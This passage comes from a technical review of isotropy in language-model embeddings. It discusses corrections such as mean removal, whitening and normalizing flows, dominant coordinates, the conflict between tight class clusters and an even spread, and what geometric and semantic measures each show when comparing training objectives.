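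Masked language modelling meets the same three conditions, so masked models should go through similar phases if the toy model is right. Researchers could test this on the Ettin models, which include matched causal and masked models with saved checkpoints. They could also check whether causal and masked models reach each phase at the same point in training. Li and colleagues describe their findings on real language models as mainly correlational.

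Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three stages of training after pretraining, and its effective rank kept changing. It rose during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers, and again during direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The preference optimization loss has the same form as InfoNCE with a single non-matching example. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then lowered the effective rank. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so the rise during that stage must come from the new text, the new training settings or more training.

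## Does an even spread mean better semantics?

Making the spread of vectors more even often improves results on tests that score vectors by their cosines, but these gains seem to come from suppressing a few unhelpful directions. For other tasks, an uneven spread can be just as good or better. Researchers who compare pretraining objectives often treat a more even spread as an improvement in itself, and most of the evidence for this comes from the cosine-based tests.

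### Removing the mean and the top directions

The case for isotropy began with word2vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the word vectors in each model have a nonzero mean, with a length between a sixth and a half of the average vector length. After they subtracted the mean, about 8 of the 300 dimensions held much of the remaining variation. Their correction subtracts the mean and then removes each vector's components along the top two or three principal directions.

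| Measure | word2vec | Corrected | GloVe | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropy (1 is even) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Word similarity, seven tests | 60.7 | 61.7 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 60.9 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 56.8 |
| Sorting words into categories | 67.1 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| Analogies | 72.9 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 77.2 |

Every average score rose, although GloVe's score on the RG65 noun pairs fell from 77.0 to 74.4. The category tests are small, and word2vec's nine-point gain on one of them comes from four words out of 44.

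Mu and Viswanath found that a word's position along the top two directions depends strongly on its frequency, so two common words can have a high cosine for reasons unrelated to their meaning. The correction may work because it removes this effect. If the top directions had encoded meaning instead, deleting them would have made the vectors just as even but probably worse at representing meaning.

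### Correcting BERT's sentence vectors

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, applied a similar idea to BERT. They left BERT unchanged and trained a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps BERT's sentence vectors onto an evenly spread Gaussian distribution. An invertible map can't add information about a sentence, so any gain from the mapping means BERT's vectors already held information that cosine similarity didn't capture.

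The average score over seven similarity tests rose from 63.7 to 69.6 when the flow learned from the tests' own sentences, without their ratings. When it learned from other text, the average rose only to 65.4. A correction that evens out one collection of sentences may therefore improve scores much less on another.

Whitening is simpler because it needs no training. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) tried it on four models in *WhiteningBERT*, averaging the first and last layers. The table gives the average score over the same seven tests and the score on one of them, SICK.

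| Model | Average | Whitened | SICK | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.0 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| RoBERTa | 59.5 | 67.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| DistilBERT | 64.1 | 68.3 | 63.8 | 58.3 |
| LaBSE | 71.6 | 71.7 | 68.4 | 63.3 |

Whitening makes the covariance the same in every direction, so all four whitened models have an IsoScore of 1 on the sentences used to compute the whitening transform. LaBSE still leads by more than three points. Its training included a task that pulls translations of the same sentence together, which probably explains some of the lead, though LaBSE also learned from different data. Whitening lowered every model's SICK score. For BERT, adding the first layer to the last raised the average score by 7.0 points, more than the 4.8 that whitening then added.

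Whitening remains in use. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), for example, uses it to help choose training examples.

### A handful of coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high cosines. The cosine of two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate,

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{|u|\,|v|},$$

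so they could average each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table shows each transformer's most anisotropic layer.

| Model | Objective | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CLM | 0.89 | 76% |
| BERT | MLM | 0.51 | 88% |
| RoBERTa | MLM | 0.75 | 66% |
| XLNet | Predicting tokens in shuffled order | 0.98 | 99.6% |
| word2vec | Fixed word vectors | 0.13 | 3% |
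| GloVe | Fixed word vectors | 0.10 | 11% |

All the transformers have such dominant coordinates, whatever their objective. Without the five coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine, it did not exceed 0.25 in any layer, and the models looked much more alike. Most of the difference in average cosine between these models therefore comes from about five of their 768 coordinates.

A coordinate with the same large value for every token would raise all cosines with little effect on which pairs are closest. But some of the dominant coordinates also vary a lot between tokens, and removing them can change most of the pairs that look similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones. The figure was 23% when they removed three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer.

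The models themselves depend less on these coordinates. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions. This is possible because the output vectors can compensate for a stretched coordinate. In the layers below, the dominant coordinates often respond to full stops or to the first position in the text.

They recommend standardizing each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer of all four transformers, except BERT's early layers. The late layers, which had looked poor, then did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting only the mean helped little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their dominant coordinates still varied too much. Mu and Viswanath's correction also failed in the last layer of GPT-2,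 no matter how many directions it removed.

A model can therefore score low on word similarity because the test uses raw cosines rather than because the model lacks semantic information. This may explain some of CLIP's lead over GPT-2 on word similarity, since Wolfe and Caliskan compared raw cosines.

### Clusters and evenness

Tight clusters can make classification easier, even when they make the overall spread less even. For example, two equally common classes of points in two dimensions could form an even cloud, with class centres at −0.5 and 0.5 on the horizontal axis and enough noise to make the total variance 1 in each direction. The best classifier is then a vertical line through the origin, which is right 72% of the time. If the centres move to −3 and 3 and the noise variance falls to 0.25 in each direction, the same line is almost never wrong, but nearly all the variance is horizontal.

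| Cloud | Variance, horizontal and vertical | IsoScore | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even cloud, two overlapping classes | 1 and 1 | 1 | 72% |
| Two tight clusters | 9.25 and 0.25 | 0.05 | Almost 100% |
| The same two clusters, whitened | 1 and 1 | 1 | Almost 100% |
| Four tight clusters, corners of a square | 9.25 and 9.25 | 1 | Almost 100% |

The average cosine is 0 in all four cases, so it can't distinguish them.

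Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that the conflict in the first two rows is general. They measure clustering with the silhouette score, $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own class and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other class. The score is high when points are close to their own class and far from other classes.

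They then write the variance along principal direction $i$ in terms of the distances between all pairs of the $n$ points:

$$V_i = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{x, y} (x_i - y_i)^2.$$

IsoScore is highest when the variances $V_i$ are all equal, which maximizes the cosine between the list of variances and a list of ones. The cosine's numerator is the sum of the $V_i$, so it grows with every pairwise distance. "Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers" concludes that isotropy requires large distances between all points, including those in the same class, whereas good clusters require small distances within a class. The paper argues that a linear classifier has the same requirement as the silhouette score, because it would ideally put all the points of a class in one place.

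The weak step is leaving out the cosine's denominator, an acknowledged omission. Doubling every distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so the cosine stays the same. IsoScore therefore rewards equal variances regardless of how large the distances are. The four clusters at the corners of a square are tight, well separated and perfectly isotropic.

Tight class clusters and an even spread still conflict when there are few classes. The total covariance is the covariance within classes plus that of the class centres, and $k$ centres span at most $k - 1$ directions. As the clusters tighten in $d$ dimensions, the participation ratio therefore falls to at most $k - 1$ and IsoScore to at most $(k-2)/(d-1)$, which is about 0.01 for ten classes in 768 dimensions. In next-token prediction, the vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so hidden states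 could cluster tightly by next token and still spread evenly.

Linear classification by itself doesn't require unevenness either. Whitening the two tight clusters raises their IsoScore to 1, and a line still separates them. But the average cosine between two points of the same class falls from 0.97 to 0.61, because whitening enlarges the vertical noise. So whitening can lower scores on a similarity test without removing any information, which may be what happened on SICK.

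As a check, Mickus and colleagues directly adjusted sentence and word vectors to improve a linear classifier on four datasets. IsoScore fell while the silhouette score rose, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare successive steps of the same training runs, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions would give similar values. The researchers also didn't test whether the adjusted vectors helped on new data.

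Other studies support this view. *Shrink the longest* (Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky, 2025) reports that Cai et al. (2021) found contextual vectors to be anisotropic overall but much more isotropic within clusters. We would expect this if the distances between cluster centres caused much of the unevenness. Mickus and colleagues report that Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) clustered texts well using highly anisotropic vectors.

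### Changing isotropy during fine-tuning

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested the effect of isotropy by changing it during fine-tuning. They added a term to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star).$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes the hidden states of all layers towards an even spread, and a negative one pushes them away from it. IsoScore$^\star$ is a version of IsoScore that works on small batches. The ordinary score is too low on small batches because $n$ vectors vary in at most $n - 1$ directions. With 100 vectors in 768 dimensions, the score can't exceed 0.13, even if the vectors come from a perfectly even distribution. Rudman and Eickhoff therefore combine each batch's covariance with one computed from 250,000 tokens.

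Across three language models and nine tasks, making the hidden states less isotropic usually improved performance, and making them more isotropic reduced it on nearly all tasks. In the same experiments, the older penalty on average cosine moved the mean of the vectors but didn't change their isotropy. Earlier studies that used average cosine to measure "isotropy" may therefore have credited it with benefits that came from moving the mean closer to zero.

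These results concern fine-tuning, which often sorts texts into a few classes. With only a few classes, tight clusters must be anisotropic. The results don't show that a less isotropic pretrained model is a better starting point.

Large changes in spread made little difference to performance in experiments by Kudrjashov and colleagues. They tried to even out the spread without disturbing the classes by adding a loss that rewards equal spacing between neighbouring vectors within each class. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognize paraphrases, the share of centred variance in the top direction fell from 0.83 to 0.61, but the score rose only from 0.908 to 0.911. With BERT, the score on the same task fell from 0.892 to 0.889, and the score on judging grammar rose from 0.575 to 0.588.

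### Isotropy and accuracy in recent models

Recent work has found a strong correlation between lower isotropy and better performance. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave five causal models multiple-choice questions and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. IsoScore rose slowly over the layers, from about 0.004 to 0.012, and then fell sharply between two consecutive layers. When they varied the question set, prompt format and number of worked examples, a larger fall went with higher accuracy. The rank correlation between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy was −0.84 overall and between −0.78 and −0.92 within each model.

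At the same point, the hidden states separate by answer letter. On one set of easy science questions, answers decoded directly from Qwen3-8B's hidden state were right 33% of the time before IsoScore fell and 96% of the time after. The fall may therefore be a by-product of the model selecting an answer. If the model can answer most of the questions, the hidden states form a few tight clusters and IsoScore has to drop.

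Coskun and colleagues argue that the fall itself matters, because deleting the top ten principal directions just after it cut accuracy by up to 40%, while deleting them in earlier layers made little difference. Qwen3-8B was an exception. It lost little accuracy because its clusters formed again in later layers. But with only a few answer letters, the ten directions probably contain the answer, so deleting them removes that information along with the unevenness. A better test would shrink the directions instead of deleting them, then restore their size before the final prediction.

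The correlation describes how one model behaves on easier and harder questions, so it does not show which of two models is better. Kulkarni and colleagues compared 108 models and found that no geometric measure reliably predicted performance, although all of the models were small and causal.

*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) reports the more familiar pattern, in which a more even spread goes with better semantics. Multilingual models are worse at telling word senses apart and are also slightly less isotropic. The difference in isotropy is only 0.02 in average cosine distance after centring, and limited capacity could cause both problems.

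Ben-Artzy and Schwartz provide clearer evidence that hidden states can be more evenly spread without holding more usable information. They compressed the hidden states of Pythia and of the much more isotropic Mamba through bottlenecks of various widths, then measured how much the predictions changed. At the same width, compression changed both models' predictions by about the same amount in every layer except Mamba's last, which was more sensitive.

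### Which comparisons need both measures

Comparisons between contrastive and token-prediction objectives need both a geometric and a semantic measure. A semantic test based on raw cosines can favour the contrastive model, whose loss trains cosines directly, even if both models encode the same information. Researchers should measure the spread, standardize or whiten both models' vectors, and repeat the semantic test. If the gap between the models' scores closes, it came from the spread, but if it remains, as LaBSE's lead did, the models differ in which texts they place close together.

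The same applies to CLM and MLM models whose vectors are used without further training. After fine-tuning, task scores alone can show which objective gives the more useful model, but not that its geometry is the reason. Objectives that predict vectors, such as JEPA, always need both measures, because collapse can also lower their loss.

Researchers can skip a semantic test only if their claim is purely about geometry, for example that one objective produces a larger common offset. Even then, they should report the average cosine with and without the few largest coordinates, since these can account for most of the difference between objectives.
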